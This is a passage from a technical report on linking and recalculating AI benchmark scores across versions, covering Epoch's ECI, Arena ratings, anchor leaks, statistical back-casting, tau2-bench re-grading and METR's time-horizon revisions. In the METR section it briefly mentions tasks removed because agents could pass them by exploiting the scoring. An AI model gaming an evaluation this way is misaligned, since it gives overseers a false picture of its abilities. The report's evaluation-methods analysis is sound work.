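The zero point of the ECI scale is arbitrary, so ratios of scores are meaningless. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Sonnet's, but this does not mean it is 15% more capable. Differences between scores can be compared. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon also comes from a logistic model, which orders tasks by how long they take people.

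How reliably two sets of scores can be linked depends on how much their models and benchmarks overlap. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use, with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public data with the internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes written outside the organisation, Anthropic's internal scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones, even though both are called ECI.

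### One scale across the versions of another index

Because the Artificial Analysis index was repeatedly rebased, Zhang and colleagues fitted their item-response model to the index's separate tests. They treated a test's later results as a new test with its own difficulty if more than half of the models in two successive copies of the results had different scores and the median change was at least one percentage point. Models with results on both tests linked the two.

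This produced a set of 40 tests, from MMLU in 2024 to agent benchmarks in 2026, and ability estimates for 733 model versions. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was especially useful as a link because it had scores on 17 of the tests, spread over the whole period. Its ability is set to zero on the scale, and the unit is one standard deviation of ability across all models with a listed price.

Because the unit is a standard deviation, adding many weak models would enlarge it and shrink every gap between existing models. The ECI's unit depends on only two models, so extra weak models affect it only by changing the estimates for those two. But an error in either estimate distorts the whole ECI scale, whereas an error about one model among hundreds barely changes a standard deviation.

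The two scales agreed well. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their own measure with the ECI for the models on both scales, their estimate of how fast competitors make a model obsolete rose by only 3%, from 2.27 to 2.34. However, their measure fitted some tests less well than others, with a median correlation of 0.88 between actual and predicted scores and a low of 0.70 for one test.

### Ratings from pairwise votes

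Arena's leaderboard doesn't use tasks with right answers. People compare two anonymous models' replies and vote for the better one. Arena first turned these votes into ratings with Elo, a system from chess. After each vote, model A's rating changes by

$$K(S-E),\qquad E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the expected result, and $K$ sets the size of the step. The same votes in a different order give different ratings, and recent votes count for more. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a model with fixed weights does neither.

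In December 2023 Arena switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula for $E$ but finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once, so the order of the votes no longer matters. The model also closely resembles the item-response formula, with an opponent's rating in place of a task's difficulty and the same slope for every match.

Because that slope is fixed, a 400-point gap always means odds of ten to one. Fixing one model's rating then sets the level of the whole scale. Artificial Analysis pins a version of GPT-5.5 at 1,000 in its office-project test AA-Briefcase, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 in GDPval-AA. A rating of 1,600 can therefore represent very different abilities in the two tests.

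The gap between two models' ratings depends on how often one beats the other, so it can change even when one rating is pinned. If model B is pinned at 1,000 and model A beats it 64% of the time, A's rating is 1,100. If the maintainer then introduces harder prompts or more careful judges and A wins 76% of the time, A's rating rises to 1,200, even though neither model has changed.

A new formula can also stretch the spacing with no new votes, as happened in version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis adopted Crowd-BT, a version of Bradley-Terry that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form, if a judge reports the true preference with probability $\eta$, the share of verdicts that A wins is

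$$\eta p+(1-\eta)(1-p),$$

where $p$ is A's true chance of winning. With a judge who is right 90% of the time, a recorded win rate of 64% implies a true rate of 67.5%, and the gap grows from 100 points to 127. For a recorded rate of 85%, it grows from 301 points to 470. The larger gap grows by 56% and the smaller by 27%, so even pinning a second model wouldn't make the old and new ratings match. Artificial Analysis reported that ratings shifted but the order largely held, as one would expect from a change of this kind.

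Arena's style adjustment, introduced in August 2024, changed what the ratings measure. Voters tend to prefer long, heavily formatted replies. Arena added the differences in length, headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot(z_A-z_B),$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z$ describes the style of its reply, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of style on votes. If A leads B by 100 points, and its longer replies account for 0.2 of its log-odds of winning, the adjusted lead is 65 points. A model with a plain style could gain from the same adjustment, so no single formula converts old ratings into new ones. Arena didn't need such a formula, because it could fit the new model to its stored votes.

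Whether the adjusted ratings are better is debatable. A long reply may win because it looks impressive or because it covers something the short one left out, and votes alone don't show which. Neither change to the formula addresses the *Leaderboard Illusion* critique, which concerns how developers choose the models they enter.

### One ability or several?

The models described above, apart from Arena's style terms, reduce each AI model to one number. This can go wrong if the anchors cover only part of a test. The Center for Assessment (2021) gives the example of an exam that has multiple-choice and written questions but repeats only the multiple-choice ones. If students get better at writing but not at multiple choice, the anchors show no improvement. The analysts then conclude that this year's written questions were easier, and the results leave out the real gain.

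An AI benchmark that kept only its coding tasks as anchors would have the same fault. Models that had improved at reading long documents would do well on the new document tasks, and the link would underestimate the difficulty of those tasks. A maintainer can guard against this by choosing anchors from every category in roughly the proportions of the full test.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on which a model can be well above or below its general score. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* goes further and scores every test-taker on four abilities. It argues mainly that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both. This is a strong objection to putting people and AI on one scale, but a weaker one to an index of only AI models, whose scores tend to rise together.

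Zhang and colleagues also checked how much the choice of tests mattered. The estimated effect of ability on demand fell from 2.86 to 2.00 when they measured ability with agent tests alone, and from 2.75 to 2.48 when they used knowledge tests alone. Part of each fall may be noise, because fewer tests measure ability less precisely. Even so, the 30% fall with agent tests is a reason to repeat an analysis with different sets of tests before relying on the size of the effect.

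### Anchors that change

A question can get easier without any change to its wording. NAEP asked the same question about acid rain four times between 1978 and 1988, and students got better at it. Kolen, drawing on work by the testing researcher Rebecca Zwick, attributes this to news coverage of acid rain rather than better knowledge of science. NAEP therefore checks whether old questions still work the same way. In 1994 its analysts found that three of the 195 questions in the reading trend test did not, and treated them as new questions with new difficulties.

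An AI agent's harness plays much the same role as the booklet did in 1986. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment, extra computing resources alone raised an agent's score. A task is therefore a sound anchor only if the agent attempts it with the same tools and limits both times.

Models used as anchors also need fixed settings. Epoch AI measured 55% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, whereas Anthropic had reported 65%. If the anchor's scores on the old and new tests were measured under different settings, the effect of those settings could be mistaken for a difference in difficulty. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its public name, so Zhang and colleagues counted each update as a separate model.

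Checking anchors against each other works only if no more than a few have changed. The statistician Harvey Goldstein argued that if questions drift in difficulty, nobody can fully separate that drift from changes in the students. He preferred relative comparisons, such as whether the gap between boys and girls was narrowing. Maintainers of AI evaluations have a better option, because they can rerun an old model on the anchors. If its weights and settings are the same but its score has changed by more than noise can explain, something about the test has changed.

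### What a leaked anchor does

Leaks are harder to catch this way, because a model trained before the leak will score the same as it used to. The task has become easier only for newer models whose training data included the answer.

In the three-task example, suppose the hard task leaks before the maintainer tests the new models on version 2. They now pass it so often that its estimated difficulty on version 2's scale is −0.8 instead of 0.4. Assume that version 2 has enough other tasks to keep the new model's ability at 0.8. The maintainer, unaware of the leak, repeats the calculation:

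| Anchors | $A$ | $B$ | New model's ability on version 1's scale | Estimated score on version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 1.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 83% |
| Hard task leaked | 2.50 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 98% |
| Hard task leaked, unit kept at 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 89% |
| All three leaked equally | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 95% |

The leak inflates the estimate because the link holds the hard task's difficulty constant and so attributes the better results to ability. It also raises the score of every model that the maintainer converts with these constants, including any that never saw the answer. The first error is the largest because the leaked task changes the spread of the difficulties as well as their average, which doubles the unit. With the unit fixed, the error is 1.25 times the average fall in the anchors' difficulty, which is 0.4.

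More anchors dilute the effect of a single leak and make it easier to find. With ten anchors, the leaked task would lie well off the line through the other nine, and the maintainer could drop it. With three, the maintainer could see that the tasks did not fall on one line but not which one had leaked. If all three leak equally, as in the last row, they lie exactly on a line and the check does not detect the leak.

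The ECI is partly protected against leaks because a model's score depends on several benchmarks. But the method counts a score inflated by training on the test as real capability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are. Leaks can also bias the scores of other models. If many new models score well on a leaked benchmark, the fit may underestimate its difficulty, and a model that got a middling score without training on the test will then look weaker.

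The best defence against leaks is to include private tasks among the anchors. If new models do much better than expected on the public anchors but not on private ones of similar difficulty, a leak is the likely explanation. Private tasks can also leak over time, because testing a model through its developer's service sends the questions to the developer's computers. A maintainer can retire them a few at a time and test each replacement alongside the remaining anchors before using it to link scores.

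## Recalculating past scores under a new rule

A link through shared tasks or models only estimates what an old model would score on a new test. Calculating that score directly is better if the maintainer can still run the old model or has kept its answers. Statistical agencies do much the same when they improve a method and back-cast prices or output so the whole series follows one rule.

### How agencies back-cast

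The United Nations' *Handbook on Backcasting* (2018), a draft guide for national accountants, covers methods that range from full recalculation to modelling. In a full recalculation, a statistical office applies the new method to each of its stored records. If the official list of industries changes, for example, staff give every business its new industry code and add up the sales again. This usually gives the most robust figures, but it requires detailed old records in electronic form, so offices mostly do it for recent years.

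A partial recalculation starts from totals the office has already published. According to Eurostat's *Backcasting*, the EU's methods require business registers to carry both the old and the new industry codes for at least one year. Suppose 30% of that year's sales in an old "computers" industry belong to a new "software" industry. The office can then move 30% of computer sales to software in every earlier year. The results will be wrong if software's share was growing.

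If no suitable records exist, the office can model the missing figures. It measures how the series it wants has moved with a related one in recent years, and assumes the same relationship held earlier. For example, national accountants might use the number of workers and the materials they used to estimate how much building work firms once did for themselves.

Such assumptions can greatly change the growth rate. Suppose an old series puts output at 60 in 2015 and 100 in 2025, and a new survey raises the 2025 figure to 110 because the old one missed casual work. The new survey can't show how much was missed in 2015, so the office has to make an assumption. If it assumes the same proportion was always missing, the 2015 figure becomes 66 and growth stays at 67%. If it assumes casual work was negligible in 2015, the figure stays at 60 and growth rises to 83%.

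The United Nations warns that mechanical adjustments to distant years can make past booms and recessions look larger or smaller for no economic reason, and users may then lose confidence in the whole dataset. But if a statistical office publishes too short a history, researchers will build their own conflicting versions. Zhang and colleagues had to build their own version for AI when they chain-linked the Artificial Analysis index.

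### The US retroactive price series

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has improved the US consumer price index many times without adjusting the official figures for earlier years. It publishes a second series, called the retroactive series, for researchers who want a consistent history. According to the Bureau's *R-CPI-U-RS Homepage*, this series estimates what inflation would have been if the Bureau had used its current methods since 1978.

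The two histories differ most in the early years. For 1979, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives inflation of 13.3% in the official index and 10.7% in the research series. Most of the early gap comes from housing. The old index counted house purchases and mortgage interest, but since 1983 the Bureau has instead estimated what an owner's home would cost to rent. In 1982 the official figure was lower, at 3.8% compared with 5.0% in the research series. The official index rose an average of 0.45 points a year faster between 1978 and 1998, but subtracting that amount from every year would have moved the 1982 figure in the wrong direction.

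From December 1977 to December 1998, prices rose 163.9% in the official index and 141.2% in the research series. A wage that rose at the same rate as the official index would have gained 9.4% in buying power, as measured by the research series.

The official index also determines how much Social Security payments, federal pensions and income-tax brackets rise, as Stewart and Reed (1999) point out in *CPI research series using current methods, 1978-98*. Recalculating the index could reopen disputes about payments made years ago. A separate series avoids this risk, and the Census Bureau can still use it to adjust some of its income figures.

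Stewart and Reed built the series by adjusting the index for each type of good, such as televisions or clothing. They couldn't recalculate from individual prices, partly because the early price records no longer existed. The evidence for each adjustment varied:

- Price formula: the Bureau had recalculated indexes with its new averaging formula for 1991 onwards. Stewart and Reed extended the average difference back to 1978.
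- Personal computers: an analysis of 1998 data suggested that a new allowance for quality lowered the index by about 6.5% a year. They applied this to 1987–97.
- Clothing: they raised the index by about 0.4% a year for 1978–90, on the basis of a study of the last six months of 1991.
- Hospital services: they made no adjustment. In 1997 the Bureau had changed the kind of data it collected, and the old records couldn't show what the new kind would have contained.

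Stewart and Reed were usually confident about the direction of an adjustment but less so about its size. An effect measured over six months may not have been the same a decade earlier.

### Re-running and re-grading

The maintainer of an AI benchmark can update an old score by re-running the model or re-grading its saved attempts. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show which is needed. A new first number means models need new runs, a new second number means saved attempts need new grades, and a new third number means existing scores remain valid. Version 4.0 got a new first number because it changed the time, memory and processing power available to agents and removed some tasks.

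Removing tasks doesn't require new runs by itself, because the maintainer can average the saved results for the remaining ones. This gives three options:

| Method | What the maintainer needs | Changes it can handle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombine saved results | Each model's result on each task, or each vote | Weights, removed tasks, statistical model | Almost nothing |
| Re-grade | Full attempts, plus anything else the grader reads | Answer key, grader | Computing, grading-model fees or human graders' time |
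| Re-run | The same model with known settings | Any change, including new prompts, tools and limits | Model fees and computing |

Re-running can be expensive. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, in one leaderboard run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, those runs would cost $21,600 and $6,500. Liu's re-grading of τ²-bench, by contrast, required no new agent runs or model calls.

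Re-grading also avoids the noise of new attempts. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) ran robot-control models in a simulator under two versions of a benchmark, using the same random seeds. On one set of tasks, the model SmolVLA repeated exactly the same actions in only 121 of 600 attempts. Jiang also replayed recorded actions under the other version's scoring code, accepting a replay only if it reproduced the original attempt exactly, on the same type of processor.

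The maintainer has to save more data for some tests than for others. Rescoring a multiple-choice test requires only the option the model picked, while rescoring an agent's work may require the starting state, every action and a working copy of the environment.

### Retired models and lost attempts

Statisticians can put a price recorded in 1978 into any formula devised later. An AI model's saved attempt at a task is harder to reuse, because if the prompt or tools change, the model has to be run again, and its developer may have withdrawn it.

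Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 20,575 language-technology papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of the papers relied on at least one version whose retirement the developer had announced, and 34.3% relied on at least one that had already been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so even if a model family is still available, a maintainer may not know which version to retest.

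Models used in other fields are retired about as quickly. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) covers 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. Epoch AI's index is fixed by two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the base version of GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and OpenAI scheduled the base version of GPT-5 for retirement in December 2026. Epoch AI can keep their existing results, but once both are retired it will need other models to link new benchmarks to the scale.

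A host can also withdraw a model soon after a test. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of its eight model variants became unavailable from their host a month after the measurements. One was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, so researchers could still run it on another machine, but its score might differ because of the new host's settings.

A re-run of a retired model may even appear to work. *When the Model Retires* (2026) describes applications that caught the error returned for a withdrawn model and passed it on as the model's output. An evaluation harness that did this would mark every task as failed and report a score of zero.

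Interfaces change too, and some older models can't use the newer one. The switch to typed tool calls probably explains part of GPT-4's six-point rise on the uncorrected WorkBench. A maintainer who compares an old score with a re-run through a new interface may mistake the effect of the interface for that of the new rule.

The old test may also change. By the time version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) was released, its maintainers had found nine tasks in version 2.0 that relied on outside software which had since changed. They had stored ready-made environments for the tasks, but agents could still download newer software from the internet.

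Price statisticians also lose records, but they can often use a related series instead. For 1978 to 1982, Stewart and Reed used tenants' rents to estimate changes in the cost of owning a home. If a model is no longer available and nobody saved its attempts, a maintainer can only estimate its new score from models that were tested on both versions, and those models may respond to the change differently from the missing one. Saving every attempt and checking retirement dates before planning a change is much safer. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* advises researchers who test hosted models to treat the raw output of each run as their main result and to date every measurement.

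### Re-grading τ²-bench

Saved attempts are useful only if the new grader reads them correctly. Liu tested this on τ²-bench, whose software includes a command for re-grading saved conversations between agents and simulated customers. The command replays the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the environment and applies the current grading rules. Liu installed four versions of the software and varied the grading code and the task data separately to find out which caused each change in score.

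The maintainers handled the banking change well. They announced the fix in release 1.0.1, warned that old and new banking scores were not comparable, and published scores from before and after the fix. Liu traced all the score changes to the grading code. The fix still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings.

Release 1.0.0 had changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The changelog listed these fixes but didn't warn that they affected comparisons. The fixes changed the verdicts on 77 of the 800 attempts that Liu re-graded and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anyone who re-graded only one of those two models would be comparing scores produced under different criteria.

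The telecom result was wrong. Some telecom agents work in "solo mode", with no simulated customer, and use the customer's tools themselves. The re-grading command recognised this mode by looking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and each saved call to one of those tools returned a "not found" message. The command printed warnings but no error, and reported scores 59 to 82 points lower than before, including one that fell from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the recognised name kept its recorded score, which showed that the name check was at fault.

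A maintainer would probably notice an 82-point drop. But if the same fault affected only a few attempts per model, it might lower scores by two or three points and look like a normal effect of stricter grading.

### Checking a recalculation

The maintainer should first re-grade the saved attempts under the old version. If this doesn't reproduce the published scores, the attempts are incomplete, the environment has changed or the version label is wrong, and the maintainer has to fix this before using the new version. Liu did a similar check by re-grading Claude Opus 4.5's banking attempts under release 1.0.1, which gave the official figure of 24.74%.

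Publishing the changes task by task also helps, because verdicts in the airline tests changed in both directions, and changes that cancelled out would not appear in a model's average. Liu also recommends that a re-grading command stop with an error if too many replayed calls return results that differ from the originals.

Testing a grader on cases where the correct result is known can reveal faults that a comparison of averages would miss. VLA-Arena, a benchmark for robot-control models, gives each model a safety cost that rises when, for example, an object falls. Jiang kept the robot still and applied both versions of the grader. The old version reported fallen teapots in 87% of trials and fallen objects in all 1,950 trials of the static-obstacle tasks. The new version reported no falls in 5,720 trials.

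The old version penalized fallen objects only when the robot completed its task, so the false penalty grew with the success rate. In one set of tasks, it averaged 6.85 points per success, which works out to about 5.5 points for a model that succeeded 80% of the time and 2.7 for one that succeeded 40% of the time. A single correction measured on strong models would therefore subtract too much from weak models' penalties.

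On these tasks, the same recorded actions produced opposite rankings under the old version and the rewrite, which the maintainers had labelled a "non-breaking" bug fix. The model π0 had a higher average cost than SmolVLA under the old version (6.4 against 3.9) but a much lower one under the new (1.1 against 15.3). Most of the new gap came from the robot's gripper touching obstacles. Jiang doesn't treat either order as a safety ranking.

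A benchmark maintainer can keep a small set of such cases: an agent that does nothing, a correct solution, a plausible wrong answer, and a saved attempt from every harness and mode. The saved attempts would have revealed the telecom fault. The cases should include both passes and failures, because a grader that never reported a fall would also have passed Jiang's test with the motionless robot.

Finally, readers need to know where each past score came from. The Welsh Government's *Statistics and research* policy requires staff to mark revised figures with an "r", whether the reason was a planned improvement or an error. AI benchmarks need more detail because some recalculated scores are much more reliable than others. Four labels would cover most cases:

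- Re-run: the model made new attempts under the new rule. The maintainer should give the date, provider and number of runs.
- Re-graded: the new grader marked the original attempts. Readers need both grader versions.
- Estimated: the maintainer used a formula because the model or its attempts were unavailable. The entry needs a margin of error and a list of the models used to fit the formula.
- Left alone: the score still comes from the old rule and should not join the new trend line.

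### Selection bias

Maintainers often recalculate only some of their past scores. When METR revised its time horizons, for example, it re-estimated them for 14 of 33 models. The models left out are rarely a random sample. Old closed models are the most likely to be unavailable, while anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can still run it. Maintainers also have more reason to pay for new runs of the current leaders than of other models.

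In the earlier example, a benchmark's maintainer repairs the 10% of tasks that were impossible, which raises every score by a ninth. Five successive models scored from 30 to 70 under the old rule, but only the two newest can still be re-run. The last column applies the average gain of those two, 7.2 points, to the three older models.

| Model | Old score | All five re-run | Two re-run, three left alone | Two re-run, three estimated |
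|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 37.2 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 40.0 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 57.2 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Gain from 1 to 5 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 47.8 | 40.6 |

Leaving the old scores alone overstates progress. It also makes progress seem to accelerate between models 3 and 4, where the gain appears to be 16.7 points instead of 11.1. Adjusting the old scores by the newer models' average gain from the repair understates progress, because the repair helped weak models less. A ratio fitted to the two newest models would give the right scores here, but the maintainer couldn't confirm this without testing a weaker model.

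Re-running only the leaders introduces another bias, because a model may lead partly by luck. Suppose five equally good models each have one run, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest score will be about 1.7 points above that model's true average. A new run would tend to score about 1.7 points lower even if the rule hadn't changed, and the maintainer could mistake this drop for the effect of a harder test. Making new runs under both rules or re-grading the same attempts removes the bias.

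The choice of models also limits what readers can learn from a published comparison. For version 2.1, Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired 28 of its 89 tasks and compared the old and new versions on "representative" pairs of agents and models. Most pairs scored higher on the new version, and the largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness. The announcement doesn't explain how the maintainers chose the pairs, so these gains are a poor basis for adjusting other models' scores.

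A maintainer can reduce these biases by choosing the models before seeing any new results, and by including weak models as well as leaders. If somebody saved a retired model's attempts, the maintainer can re-grade them and include that model too. If many scores still can't be recalculated, the maintainer can publish the complete old series and the shorter new one as separate lines, with the models they share marked on both.

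## METR's revisions of its time-horizon estimates

METR's time-horizon estimates are the series people most often cite as evidence of how fast AI is improving. They measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, based on how long a skilled person takes to do them. In January 2026, METR changed the tasks and the harness and re-estimated 14 models. It fixed a statistical mistake in March and published results from a new, harder set of tasks in November. METR released its data for the first two versions, so outsiders can check some of the effects of these changes.

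### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

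METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks in its January version and used an expert's estimate for those.

METR gives each model several attempts at each task, typically six to eight, and fits the curve

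$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}},$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. This is the item-response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The odds of success are then $(h/t)^\beta$. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 has even odds on a one-hour task, a 33% chance on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, the 80% horizon would be under four minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be an hour.

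Unlike in Epoch AI's index, testing a new model doesn't change METR's older estimates, because METR fits each model separately. To estimate the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The precision of a time-horizon estimate depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the current figures, reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all models. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts at a task would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was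 83%, so an eighth attempt at a task usually gives the same result as the first.

### Version 1.1

The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the suite was starting to run out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released on 29 January, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. METR left the other 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite.

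The added tasks were not in the original paper but later passed METR's quality checks. Most of the removals and updates fixed problems such as confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that an agent could easily pass by exploiting the scoring. In this report's terms, METR combined a revision with a large batch of corrections.

The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the 95% intervals for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old suite, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

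METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in version 1.0. It left out the rest because they were no longer available, needed a very different harness (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), or had been far from the frontier when they came out. It managed to run two others, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them. For seven models, the announcement gives both estimates:

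| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. An exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate falls outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. Lying within the old intervals is also a lenient test, because they show how much an estimate might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the old and new estimates share 155 tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses both sets of data, therefore warns against treating them as independent replications.

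### The separate test of the harness

METR moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether the move affected its estimates, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. The changes had no consistent direction across the five models, and their average on a logarithmic scale was a drop of about 6%.

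METR also compared success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Only three tasks differed significantly between harnesses, which is no more than chance would produce.

Three models then ran on the new tasks in both harnesses as well. Together with the first test, this gives four estimates for each, in minutes:

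| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the new tasks and random noise explain most of the changes, and that the harness explains a relatively small share. The figures for o3 support this. Switching to the new tasks raised its horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect, while changing the harness made almost no difference on the new tasks. The figures for GPT-4o are less clear. Changing only the harness lowered its horizon by 35%, and so did changing only the tasks. Changing both lowered it by about 46%, so the two effects overlap and there is no single correct way to divide the fall between them. The horizons on the new tasks are also rounded to whole minutes, which makes a large difference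 when a horizon is only five or six minutes.

Few maintainers of AI evaluations have published a test like this. Epoch AI released a new SWE-bench Verified harness two weeks later, but Epoch's changelog includes no such test for it.

### One doubling time moved and another didn't

In both version 1.0 and version 1.1, the horizons of leading models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, however, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days in version 1.0 to 131 days in version 1.1.

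METR described the change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is 21% shorter, but growth rate is inversely proportional to doubling time, so the growth rate is 26% higher. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 6.9 instead of 4.6.

The long-term trend stayed the same partly because METR could not recalculate the horizons of the earliest models. It used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both trend lines, and early points strongly influence a line's slope. Among the later models, the horizons of the GPT-4 versions fell and those of the newest models rose, which can make the recent trend steeper without changing the long-term slope.

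In an invented example, five models released in years 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 have horizons of 1, 2, 4, 16 and 64 minutes, so the horizon doubles every 12 months. A revision leaves the first three horizons unchanged, halves the fourth to 8 minutes and raises the fifth by a third, to 85. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all five still gives a doubling time of 12 months, but between the last two models the horizon now doubles every seven months. The points also fit the line less closely, and METR saw a slight change of this kind in its own fit.

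The unchanged doubling time of 196 days is therefore hard to count as confirmation of the old trend. If METR could have re-run the three early models and their horizons had fallen as GPT-4's did, the long-run doubling time would have shortened too. But their horizons might not have fallen much, because all the new tasks came from HCAST, one of the suite's three sources, and METR largely kept the separate set of very short tasks, which matter most for a model as weak as GPT-2.

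METR fitted the old post-2023 trend to more models than the new one, which could in principle explain why the two differ. As a rough check, a line fitted to the horizons and public release dates of the seven models in the first table gives a doubling time of 174 days with the version 1.0 estimates and 138 days with version 1.1. The growth rate is again 26% higher, so the different sets of models probably aren't the cause. About three-quarters of the change in slope comes from the two GPT-4 versions, so progress since 2023 looks faster mainly because METR now rates the 2023 models as weaker, and less because it rates recent ones as stronger.

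METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It calls this a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria, and thinks the better suite is worth a slight change in what the horizon measures. That is plausible, but METR also changed the human completion times of 26 existing tasks, which changes the horizons even if every agent performs as before. Fitting the curves to only the 102 unaltered tasks would help separate the two causes, and would require no new runs because both sets of results are public.

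The update raised METR's estimates of the rate of AI progress, but no model had improved between the two versions. Readers could easily mistake the new figure for news about the models. A summary in *METR time horizons now 10x year* called the faster estimates the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in the formula it used to fit the curves. The fit should choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that make a model's actual passes and failures most likely. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry explains that the software had instead maximised

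$$10\times(\text{weighted log-likelihood})-\beta^2.$$

The second term penalized steep slopes and so made every curve too shallow. Statisticians often add such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, a practice called regularization, but METR had no good reason to pull these slopes towards zero.

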